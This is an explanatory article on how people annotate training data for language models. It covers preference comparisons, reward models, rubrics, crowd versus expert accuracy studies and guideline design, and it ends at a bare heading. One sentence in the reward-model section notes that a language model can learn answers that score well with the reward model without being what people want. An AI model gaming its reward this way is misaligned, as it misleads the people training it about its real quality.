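# Human annotation of training data for language models: using lay annotators and checking their work

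## What people supply when they annotate data for a language model

Annotation is the work of producing judgements or text that developers use to train or test a model. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of existing text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Pre-training makes the model good at continuing a passage, but does not reliably lead it to produce useful answers or warnings that its information may be out of date. To train these behaviours, developers use data that people have written or judged for the purpose. An otherwise automatic process in which people supply or correct data at set points is said to have a human in the loop.

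Many of these people are lay annotators, who have no professional training in linguistics or in the subject of the text. Expert annotators have such training, or long practice in the subject or the labelling scheme. How much the difference matters depends on what the developer asks annotators to provide.

### One request, four kinds of annotation

PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models, includes the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, uses this question as its running example. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check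 a recent source.

The smallest thing an annotator can produce is a category label. Someone reads the request and marks it "factual question", or reads Flan-T5-XXL's answer and marks it "false". The developer chooses the set of labels beforehand and writes guidelines for annotators on what each label means and how to decide hard cases. A few thousand labelled examples can then train a classifier, a model that assigns the same labels to unlabelled text, and the developer can use it to sort or filter a much larger collection. The developer can also test a model by counting how often its output matches the annotators' labels.

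In a demonstration, the annotator writes the answer the model should have given, such as "Cyril Ramaphosa, since 2018" for a question about South Africa's president. The model learns to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning. The training program feeds the model the request followed by the demonstration and checks how much probability the model gave to each token the annotator wrote. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model treats "Cyril" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, which falls to about 0.5 once the probability reaches 0.6. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the answer is true, so if the annotator had written "Jacob Zuma", the same steps would have made that answer more likely.

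Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, as Liu and colleagues point out, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to write down. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to compose an ideal one. In a preference comparison, the annotator therefore sees both answers to the question about South Africa and picks the better one. In PRISM, the annotator chose GPT-4's answer.

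Finally, an annotator can write a rubric, which is a checklist for grading answers. It might award points for naming Ramaphosa and deduct points for naming a former president. The annotator can write it without seeing the answers it will be used to grade.

### How comparisons become a score

A single comparison records only which answer won. To use many of them, developers train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns one number. It is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer the developers have replaced with a part that produces a score. The link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

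P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here A and B are two answers to the same request, r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives them, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P is the probability that a person who sees both answers will choose A. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and P is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a reader can't tell from a score of 2 alone whether an answer is good.

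Nobody observes the scores directly, so training adjusts them to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the reward model puts GPT-4's answer one point ahead and the annotator chose that answer, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.3. If the annotator had chosen "Jacob Zuma" instead, the penalty would be −ln 0.27, about 1.3, and training would push the two scores more strongly, in the opposite direction.

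The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the language model can learn to give answers that score well but aren't what people want, because the reward model only approximates their preferences. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the annotators' comparisons.

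### How checklists become a score

When a program can check an answer, for example by running code, no annotator has to judge it. Checklists are for the many tasks that a program can't check. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper that helped to set the format, gives each criterion a weight and one of four categories. "Essential" is for facts or safety checks whose absence invalidates an answer, "Important" for key reasoning or completeness, "Optional" for style and extra depth, and "Pitfall" for common mistakes. In that paper, a language model drafts the checklist from a reference answer. Elsewhere, people write or edit the criteria themselves.

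A checklist for the question about South Africa could look like this, with invented weights and with the demonstration from above as a third answer:

| Criterion | Points | "Jacob Zuma" | GPT-4's answer | "Cyril Ramaphosa, since 2018" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: names Cyril Ramaphosa | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Important: warns that the answer may be out of date | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Optional: takes no more than one sentence | 1 | yes | no | yes |
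| Optional: gives the year he took office | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Pitfall: names a former president as the current one | −4 | yes | no | no |
| Total | | −3 | 7 | 7 |

A second language model usually fills in the columns. Under the grading instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026), this model receives the request, the answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or not met and gives the evidence. For a criterion with negative points, "met" means the fault is present. The grader must also require correct substance and give no credit for tone or headings.

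The common way to turn these verdicts into a reward is to add up the points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Different verdicts can produce the same total, as with the two answers in the table that score seven, though one includes a warning and the other a date. Fixed points also reflect how much a criterion should count, not how well it distinguishes the current answers. If every answer names Ramaphosa, for example, the five-point criterion doesn't help distinguish them. Their alternative, taken from the statistics of educational testing, treats each criterion as a sign of one underlying quality. With a small model, it raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard method.

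An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 requests with an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, or about 3,000 criteria in total. A small Qwen model trained on four-fifths of the requests for 50 steps, writing eight answers to each of 32 requests at every step. Grading all 12,800 answers with another model cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. The average score on the training requests rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The trained model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some about content and facts.

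Much of the appeal is economic, since people work on each criterion once and a machine applies it thousands of times. But a mistake in a criterion does more damage than a wrong choice in a comparison, because it produces a wrong verdict on every answer the criterion is applied to rather than affecting a single pair.

### Random and systematic error

Random error consists of mistakes that fall in no consistent direction. For example, an annotator might mean to choose the Ramaphosa answer but click the wrong button. Suppose 100 people who all know who the president is compare the two answers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of making such a mistake. About 90 choose correctly, and the Bradley–Terry score gap that best fits their choices is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. If the chance of a mistake doubles, the gap shrinks to ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points, but the correct answer still scores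 higher.

Systematic error consists of mistakes that lean the same way across items or annotators. Suppose the guidelines ask for short, direct answers and don't mention looking up facts. If 60 of the 100 annotators don't know who holds the office and choose "Jacob Zuma" because it is short and direct, while the other 40 choose the correct answer, the best-fitting gap between the correct answer's score and the false one's is ln(40/60), or about −0.4, so the reward model scores the false answer higher. Recruiting a thousand more annotators of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

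Real projects rarely collect 100 choices on one request, so random errors have to cancel out partly across similar requests, from which the reward model generalises. Not every disagreement is a mistake, since one user may want a two-word answer and another may want the warning.

### Who does the work

Crowd workers take small tasks from an online marketplace, usually for a fixed sum per task. For two decades the best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Krista Pawloski, who wrote *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times, began there in 2008. She tagged photographs with as many keywords as possible, so she also labeled a cloud "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". She later said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times and picked out brick kilns in satellite images. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site for full-time work,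 adds surveys, content moderation and government jobs in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*.

Vendor staff work on projects that a data company runs for a client. Most are contractors, but the company selects them and checks their work. Students have long filled the same role for universities. The image collection ImageNet started with undergraduates labelling the images. In 2007 its creator, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, moved the labelling to Mechanical Turk, where more than 49,000 workers labelled 3.2 million images. Hired professionals, such as lawyers, bankers or physicians, work on material from their own field.

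Whether someone counts as lay or expert depends on the task as well as the person. A barrister who compares two answers about drug doses is a lay annotator. Data companies use the word "expert" more freely. An undated Mercor listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials, and refers to "all experts on this project". Applicants need either a master's degree, in progress or recently finished, or a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, in almost any field.

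### The trade in late 2026

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the site had paid a few cents a task, and an old count in Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Demand for annotation continued, but the work had moved to companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, some of which sell selected workforces and expert annotation at far higher rates. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports pay of $150 an hour and more for specialists.

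Mercor shows the scale of the change, though counts of its workforce differ widely. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. Three months earlier, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that 30,000 contractors together received more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Divided among five million people, that would be 80 cents each, so the larger figure can hardly describe people who work regularly.

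Much of what these contractors produce is grading material. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge, which appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some write checklists, some grade the checklists, and others write the ideal answer that a checklist describes or invent requests that the current model fails. AI companies pay for this work because financial analyses and advertising copy, unlike computer programs, have no objective test. Recruiters look for chefs, private detectives and wildlife conservation scientists, and one advertisement was for a specialist in the humour of North American teenagers. Fortune (2026) describes the next step at Mercor, where contractors use detailed rubrics to grade an AI system's attempts at a financial memo or a legal brief.

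Lay work continues alongside expert work, sometimes at the same company. A former journalist described in 凤凰网's translation spent her first Mercor project writing requests, ideal answers and criteria. On her second, she rated conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English, judging whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Another worker, a former online tutor, plays one-minute recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. He guesses that the timings help chatbots hold a natural conversation, but nobody has told him what they are for.

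## Deciding whether lay annotators can do the work

Many projects use lay annotators only because experts are scarce and expensive. Seven practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard, whose labels they would take as correct, but lacked the time and money to use them regularly. Some arguments for lay annotators would hold even if experts cost nothing, so a project with enough money for experts may still have reason to use lay annotators.

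### The case for lay annotators

Low prices matter mostly because they let a developer collect more labels. If each label costs a tenth as much, the same budget covers ten times as many items, or ten people labeling each item. Speed also helps, because a developer who gets labels back in a day can find a fault in the task and run it again.

Lay annotators also know a great deal already. Anyone fluent in English can see that "Crude Oil Prices Slump" implies that oil prices dropped, or that the president of a company is not a head of state. These judgements come from ordinary competence in the language, although a linguist could also name the inferences and describe their structure.

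This argument depends on the annotators being fluent, which readers can seldom check from published work. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%.

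For some tasks, the developer wants to measure readers' reactions. Whether a joke is offensive or an explanation is clear depends on who is reading, and a few experts with similar backgrounds are a poor sample of readers. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that such groups can agree closely while amplifying biases they share. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators' demographic backgrounds affected their judgements of offensiveness, and their social and political attitudes affected their labels for sexism. A large pool of lay annotators can cover more of this variation if the developer recruits for it.

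Finally, independent errors tend to average out. Suppose several people rate how frightening some headlines are, and a developer compares their ratings with the average rating from a group of experts. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Let r be the correlation between one lay annotator and the expert average, and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two lay annotators. If the lay annotators are interchangeable, the average of n of them has this correlation with the experts:

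R(n) = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from adding n sets of ratings, each scaled to a variance of 1. The covariance of the sum with the expert average is nr, and the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing nr by the square root of that variance gives R(n).

With r = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, four annotators reach 0.58 and ten reach 0.66. As n grows, R(n) approaches r/√ρ, which is 0.73 here. If ρ is instead 0.8, because the lay annotators share a misunderstanding that the experts don't have, four annotators reach only 0.43 and a thousand reach only 0.45. A group of lay annotators who disagree with one another can therefore be more useful than a group who agree, if the individual annotators in both groups agree equally well with the experts.

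### Five language tasks on Mechanical Turk

In the best-known test of these arguments, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to repeat five annotation tasks that already had reference labels (*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, 2008). They kept the instructions short, gave examples where they could and collected ten independent labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about 840 labels per dollar.

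| Task | Items | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating emotions in headlines | 100 headlines, seven scales | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.67 correlation with experts, averaged over six emotions | 0.58 for one expert |
| Rating how similar two words are | 30 pairs | 300 | $0.20 | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in a previous study with ten people |
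| Textual entailment | 800 sentence pairs | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | experts agree on 91–96% |
| Ordering two events | 462 verb pairs | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | no expert figure for this version |
| Choosing the sense of "president" | 177 passages | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best automatic system |

In textual entailment, the annotator decides whether one sentence follows from another, as with the two sentences about oil prices. The majority vote of ten workers matched the reference label in 89.7% of cases. In separate studies of parts of the same collection, experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the workers were plainly a little worse than experts. Snow and colleagues then gave more weight to workers who had done well on items with known answers, which raised accuracy by an average of four percentage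 points. On "president", the workers disagreed with the reference label only once, and in that case the reference label was wrong.

Completion time varied more than price. Ten workers finished the word-similarity task within 11 minutes after it was posted on the site, while the entailment task took 89 hours.

The emotion task allows the closest comparison, because six experts had each rated the same headlines. In a sample annotation, the headline "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'" scored 30 out of 100 for fear and 0 for joy. Snow and colleagues measured how well each expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five, then measured the workers against the experts in the same way. They averaged the ratings within every possible group of one to ten workers to find how many workers it took to do at least as well as a typical expert.

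| Emotion | One expert | One worker | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | more than 10 |
| Average of the six | 0.576 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 4 |

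A single worker did worse than a single expert on every emotion, but four workers together did slightly better than one expert on average. This result is the source of the often-repeated rule that four lay labels match one expert label. At 3,500 labels per dollar, a dollar bought the equivalent of 875 expert labels. But the number of workers needed to match an expert varied widely by emotion, from two for anger to nine for surprise.

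"Fear" is the exception, since even ten workers fell short of one expert. The experts agreed with one another especially strongly on fear, which made their standard harder to reach. The shortfall doesn't show that lay readers are bad at recognising fear, because ten workers came closer to the experts on fear than on joy, where they did match an expert. Putting the figures for one and ten workers into the averaging formula gives ρ ≈ 0.30 for fear, which suggests that it would take 15 workers to reach the expert's 0.711. The same method predicts 0.54 for two workers on anger and 0.48 for nine on surprise, both of which match the results, so the estimate for fear is at least reasonable, though nobody tested it with 15 workers.

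### Training on lay labels

Close agreement with experts is useful, but developers mostly want labels that will train a good model. Snow and colleagues therefore trained a simple program on 100 of the headlines and tested it on 900 others. The program gave each word the average emotion score of the training headlines that contained it. If "nuclear" appeared in two headlines with fear scores of 30 and 50, its fear score would be 40. To score a new headline, the program averaged the scores of the headline's words, leaving out any that had not appeared in the training headlines.

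When each version of the program was trained on one expert's ratings, its output had an average correlation of 0.116 with the average ratings of the other five experts across the six emotions. The correlation was 0.135 for versions trained on one worker rating per headline and 0.185 for versions trained on the average of ten. Ten workers' ratings produced a better program than one expert's for every emotion except joy.

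An individual worker was a worse annotator than an expert, but ratings from one worker per headline made better training data than an expert's ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest this is because such a set usually contains ratings from several people. If an expert finds most political news frightening, that tendency will affect the ratings throughout the training data. The tendencies of different workers partly offset one another, as they do in averaging, but here this happens across headlines rather than within one.

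I would be a mistake to lean heavily on these figures, though.

Even the version trained on ten workers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.185 with the experts, so the program was poor whoever supplied the labels. The comparison also used ten workers but only one expert, and the tendencies of several experts would have offset one another too.

### How far the 2008 results reach

Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Their results therefore show what lay annotators can do on tasks already chosen to suit them.

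The event task shows how much the choice matters. It came from TimeBank, a collection of annotated news that has 14 possible relations between two events, which can be nouns or verbs. Snow and colleagues kept only pairs of verbs that the experts had already labelled "strictly before" or "strictly after", and asked workers which event came first. The workers scored 94%, while experts agreed with one another 77% of the time on the full task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the workers had two options instead of 14 and didn't see the pairs with less clear relations. A developer who needs to know whether one event happened during another would learn little from the workers' score.

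Other tasks were narrow too. The word-sense task covered one noun with three meanings, and automatic systems were already nearly perfect at it. In the word-similarity task, the reference ratings were averages from 38 participants in an earlier study, so the workers had no specialist standard to meet. In every task, workers chose from a list or gave a number within a range, and they never had to mark a passage, write an answer or check a fact.

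The prices are also dated. Workers received two cents for rating 30 pairs of words, so someone who took two minutes would have earned 60 cents an hour. Costs are very different for researchers who pay a minimum hourly rate, as the restaurant-review study below shows.

In a newer study of a similar kind, *Why They Link* (2026), lay labels largely matched the researchers' own. Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk labelled people's reasons for putting links in their Twitter posts, and the researchers then labelled 775 of the posts themselves. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.793, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But all 775 were posts on which the workers had already reached a high consensus. Those posts made up 77.5% of the results, and the kappa doesn't measure how good the labels were for the rest.

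### Category labels and exact passages

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing where lay annotation stops working, because it compares an easy task and a harder one on the same kind of text, German restaurant reviews. The researchers collected labels for 1,000 sentences from crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert. They trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, using reference labels from two experienced annotators.

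In the easier task, annotators chose which of five categories a sentence was about (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and marked the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. "Das Personal war freundlich und zuvorkommend" ("The staff were friendly and obliging") gets "service, positive". In the harder task, annotators also marked the exact words that named what the opinion was about, here "Personal". If the sentence didn't name it, as in "It tasted really good", they marked no words but still recorded the category and the opinion.

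Thirty crowd workers from the marketplace Prolific each labelled 200 sentences for one of the two tasks, so three people read every sentence. Students with a background in computing worked the same way. A majority vote decided the final labels.

The scores below are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model finds. If there are 100 correct labels and a model produces 90 labels, 80 of them correct, its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84, reported below as 84.

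| Task | Model | Crowd | Students | Expert | Expert minus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | BERT-CLF | 77.0 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 1.3 |
| Categories | Hier-GCN | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Categories | Gemma, with 50 examples in its prompt | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 0.3 |
| Categories | LLaMA, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 0.8 |
| Exact passages | Paraphrase | 52.8 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 8.9 |
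| Exact passages | MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 12.7 |
| Exact passages | Gemma, with 50 examples in its prompt | 58.6 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 4.8 |
| Exact passages | LLaMA, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 6.0 |

For assigning categories, the expert's labels gave an average advantage of only 0.6 points over the crowd's, and choosing a better model made far more difference than choosing better annotators. The expert's average advantage was 8.1 points for marking exact passages. The students' labels gave results between the expert's and the crowd's with every model.

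The crowd workers' passages were often too long or broke off partway through a phrase, and some workers split a phrase of several words into separate annotations. Donhauser and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of annotators with F1. Crowd workers scored 79 on categories but only 32 on passages. Students scored 51 on passages but only 63 on categories, mainly because two of them had misread the guidelines. Experience doesn't explain the students' advantage on passages, since eight of the 15 students on that task had never annotated anything before, compared with four of the 15 crowd workers.

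The voting rule made the damage worse. An annotation was kept only if a majority agreed on the category, the opinion and the exact words. Suppose three people recognise that a sentence describes the staff as friendly, but one marks "Personal", another "Das Personal" and the third the whole sentence. No version has a majority, so the annotation is discarded. The sentence stays in the training data with nothing marked, and the model learns to treat it as containing no opinion.

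The sizes of the resulting datasets fit this explanation. On the category task, the crowd had 1,282 labels after voting and the expert had 1,244. On the passage task, the crowd had 1,040, 27% fewer than the expert's 1,426. Some of the gap between the crowd and the expert therefore comes from how the researchers combined the labels, and a rule that accepted overlapping passages might have narrowed it. Donhauser and colleagues suggest trying looser boundaries and other ways of combining labels.

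The expert also had a large advantage over the novices. This was a single doctoral student who had helped curate the original dataset and who revised its existing labels instead of labeling sentences from scratch. The student accepted 1,333 annotations, changed 92 and removed 10, so about 93% stayed as they were. The category labels were the passage labels with the marked words removed. The study thus compares three novices starting from scratch with labels that had already been curated and were then reviewed again. It can't show how well one expert working alone would have done, or separate skill at reading from familiarity with the scheme's conventions about where a passage begins and ends.

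That familiarity was probably most of the expert's advantage. Understanding these reviews takes no professional knowledge of restaurants, and the category results suggest that the crowd understood them well. Marking "Personal" rather than "Das Personal" is a convention that a lay annotator can learn with practice.

The crowd workers earned £9 an hour and finished each task within two days. The two tasks cost about £828 in total, including the platform's fees, or 41p for a sentence with three readings (14p per reading). This was modest, but far more than the eighth of a US cent or so per label that Snow and colleagues paid on Mechanical Turk in 2008. The students worked for course credit and took several weeks. The expert's revision took only a few hours, but a project without earlier labels to revise would have needed much more of an expert's time.

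### Careful readers without specialist knowledge

The gap between students and crowd workers could mean that care and practice matter more than expertise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) includes a small relevant comparison. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled texts from published studies, recruited 165 crowd workers to apply the same written rules, and asked specialists with doctorates to label some of the same texts.

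Two specialists judged whether passages from United Nations speeches treated climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy. Each group read ten easy texts, on which 13 language models had mostly agreed, and ten hard ones.

On the easy texts, specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time and with the doctoral students 90% of the time, but with individual crowd workers only 68% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. Specialist knowledge of climate security or World Bank lending added very little to what a careful reader with general training could do. Nakamura and colleagues mention that crowd workers tend to have less training, less expertise and less reason to pay attention, but the comparison can't separate these causes or show how well a vote among several workers would have done.

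On the hard texts, specialists agreed with one another only 60% of the time and with the doctoral students 56% of the time. Hiring specialists would have made the labels more expensive without settling what the right answers were.

The percentages are rough because they come from 40 texts and five specialists, but they still suggest looking for annotators between the cheapest crowd workers and the most qualified experts. Attentive graduates may be good enough for a task that hurried crowd workers do poorly.

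### Answers that lay annotators cannot check

In all these tasks, the evidence was in the text, so annotators could work out what a sentence meant by reading it carefully. Developers also ask annotators to judge answers about medicine, law or chemistry, where careful reading isn't enough.

The GPQA test shows how large the difference between experts and non-experts can be. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists and published in 2023 by David Rein and colleagues. Other people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have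 given 25%.

GPQA shows that time, intelligence and a search engine aren't always a substitute for training in the subject. Its question writers set out to produce questions that outsiders couldn't answer, so it doesn't show how common such questions are in ordinary use. Voting wouldn't help on questions where most outsiders find the same wrong option convincing.

Annotators who compare two model answers can also be confident without knowing whether an answer is correct. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues collected answers from three language models to 30 medical questions that people posted online. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, potential harm and similar qualities. Ten lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand, how much they trusted them and whether they could act on them. Neither group knew which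 model wrote which answer.

The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers as the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The lay participants gave all three models similarly high ratings. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. A reward model trained on the lay ratings would have received little signal to score ChatGPT's answers above the others, and might have learned to favour simpler answers over more complete ones.

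But the two groups answered different questions, so the study doesn't show that lay people misjudge medical accuracy when asked about it directly. The lay group was also small and fairly uniform. Nine of the ten participants lived in Europe, and their average age was about 25.

There is a similar reason for caution in law. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK participants legal advice from lawyers and from a language model, and asked how willing they would be to act on it. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. This was true in an experiment with 100 people, half of whom didn't know the source, and in another with 78. The participants were recruited through Prolific, as were Donhauser and colleagues' crowd workers.

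One of the questions came from someone whose neighbour seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer cited section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, under which development, including demolition, needs planning permission. The model cited section 196 of the same Act and described it as a rule about conservation areas. The question didn't say the house was in a conservation area, but to someone without legal training both answers look equally official. The experiments show that a lay preference can come from something other than legal correctness. They measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so they don't show that participants preferred worse advice.

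Researchers often assume, without testing it, that lay annotators can't do specialist work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used expert labels from five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. They left out a comparison with crowd workers because they doubted that the crowd's labels would be satisfactory. They may well be right, but a task's field is a weak guide to whether lay annotators can do it. Finding the date in a contract requires much less legal knowledge than deciding whether one of its clauses is enforceable.

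Specialists don't always agree on the correct answer either. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two researchers with training in French civil law read 1,015 pairs of court passages and legal articles and decided whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. One said yes to half the pairs and the other to about two thirds, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.33. A third researcher settled the 339 disagreements. A developer who had hired only one of the two would not have known that the other would have labeled a third of the pairs differently.

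### Choosing annotators by the type of task

The evidence favours choosing annotators who know enough to recognise a correct answer, rather than matching them to the subject of the text.

| What the annotator has to judge | Whom to use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning or sentiment that a fluent reader can confirm from the text | Lay annotators, several for each item | A short list of labels, with an example of each |
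| The reader's own reaction, such as whether an answer is clear or offensive | Lay annotators from the groups who will use the model | Recruitment that covers the range of those groups |
| Exact passages, or many closely related categories | Lay annotators with practice in the scheme, or expert annotators | A simpler version of the task first, if its labels would be enough |
| Correctness that depends on knowledge from outside the text | Specialists in that field, at least two for a sample of items | Lay annotators only for clarity and tone |

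Many tasks belong in more than one row. Someone comparing two medical answers, for example, has to weigh accuracy against clarity and make a single choice. Splitting the work is safer. Physicians can reject answers that are wrong or dangerous, and lay readers can then choose the clearest of the rest. This also saves the physicians time, because they no longer have to judge style.

When it isn't obvious which row a task belongs in, the developer can give the same small sample to a few lay annotators and at least two experts. If the experts disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the lay annotators, more expertise is unlikely to help. If the experts agree with each other but not with the lay annotators, the lay annotators may need practice, or the task may require knowledge they don't have. Giving them a second sample after some practice can help the developer tell which is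 the case.

Price matters only once lay annotators have shown that they can reach the necessary standard. Suppose lay annotators cost $12 an hour, an expert costs $150, and they all work at the same speed. A group of up to 12 lay annotators is then cheaper than the expert. By the 2008 figures, rating headlines for anger would take two lay annotators and cost $24 for the number of headlines one person can rate in an hour. Rating them for surprise would take nine and cost $108. Rating them for fear would take an estimated 15 and cost $180, so the expert would be cheaper.

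## Writing the guidelines and preparing the annotators

A developer can write down conventions, such as marking "Personal" rather than "Das Personal" in the restaurant reviews, so that annotators rely less on experience. Developers usually define the label, write rules and examples, try them on a small sample, read the disagreements and revise. They recruit, test and train annotators for the main project after that, because they learn little from testing annotators while the guidelines are still unclear.

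### Defining the label

The developer first has to decide how much text each label should cover. One researcher interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team labeled whole exchanges instead of single sentences, expecting annotators to agree more. But a claim repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, although the repetition might affect a listener more.

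The guidelines then need a definition and rules for the cases near its edge. For the label "false", applied to answers about South Africa's president, they might read like this invented example:

| Part of the guidelines | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Mark an answer "false" if it makes at least one factual statement that was untrue on the date of the request. |
| Include | Answers that name a former president as the current one, such as "Jacob Zuma". |
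| Exclude | Answers that are true but rude, incomplete or badly written. |
| Mixed cases | An answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa but gives the wrong year for his taking office is "false". |
| Unclear cases | If five minutes of searching don't settle the matter, choose "cannot tell". |

Without the fourth rule, two careful people could differ over the wrong year, and neither would be making a mistake.

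In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) measured how much this kind of detail helps, though with photographs instead of text. They asked 307 people on Prolific to mark the same 100 building entrances as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. Each person received one of three sets of instructions at random. The vaguest required only that a wheelchair user could enter "without help by another person". The middle version ruled out steps, allowed a "small doorstep" where technically necessary, and required ramps to be easy to use and safe. The most detailed version limited doorsteps to 2 cm, prompted people to consider whether they saw a stair or only a doorstep, and required a handrail on every ramp.

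Accuracy was 74.9% with the vague instructions, 76.8% with the middle version and 85.6% with the detailed one. Most of the gain came from spelling out what "small" and "safe" meant. Annotators with previous experience were only about two percentage points more accurate. Annotators took longer with the detailed instructions than with the vague ones (2.95 seconds per image, up from 2.56), but they also got more images right, so the time per correct label hardly changed (3.45 seconds, up from 3.42).

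The researchers measured accuracy against answers that one of them had set by applying the detailed rules. Someone with the vague instructions who thought a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail was therefore marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. The experiment shows how well people reproduced the researcher's definition, not how well they judged access. Guidelines are meant to help annotators reproduce a definition, but detailed guidelines can spread a bad definition as efficiently as a good one.

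### Splitting one question into two

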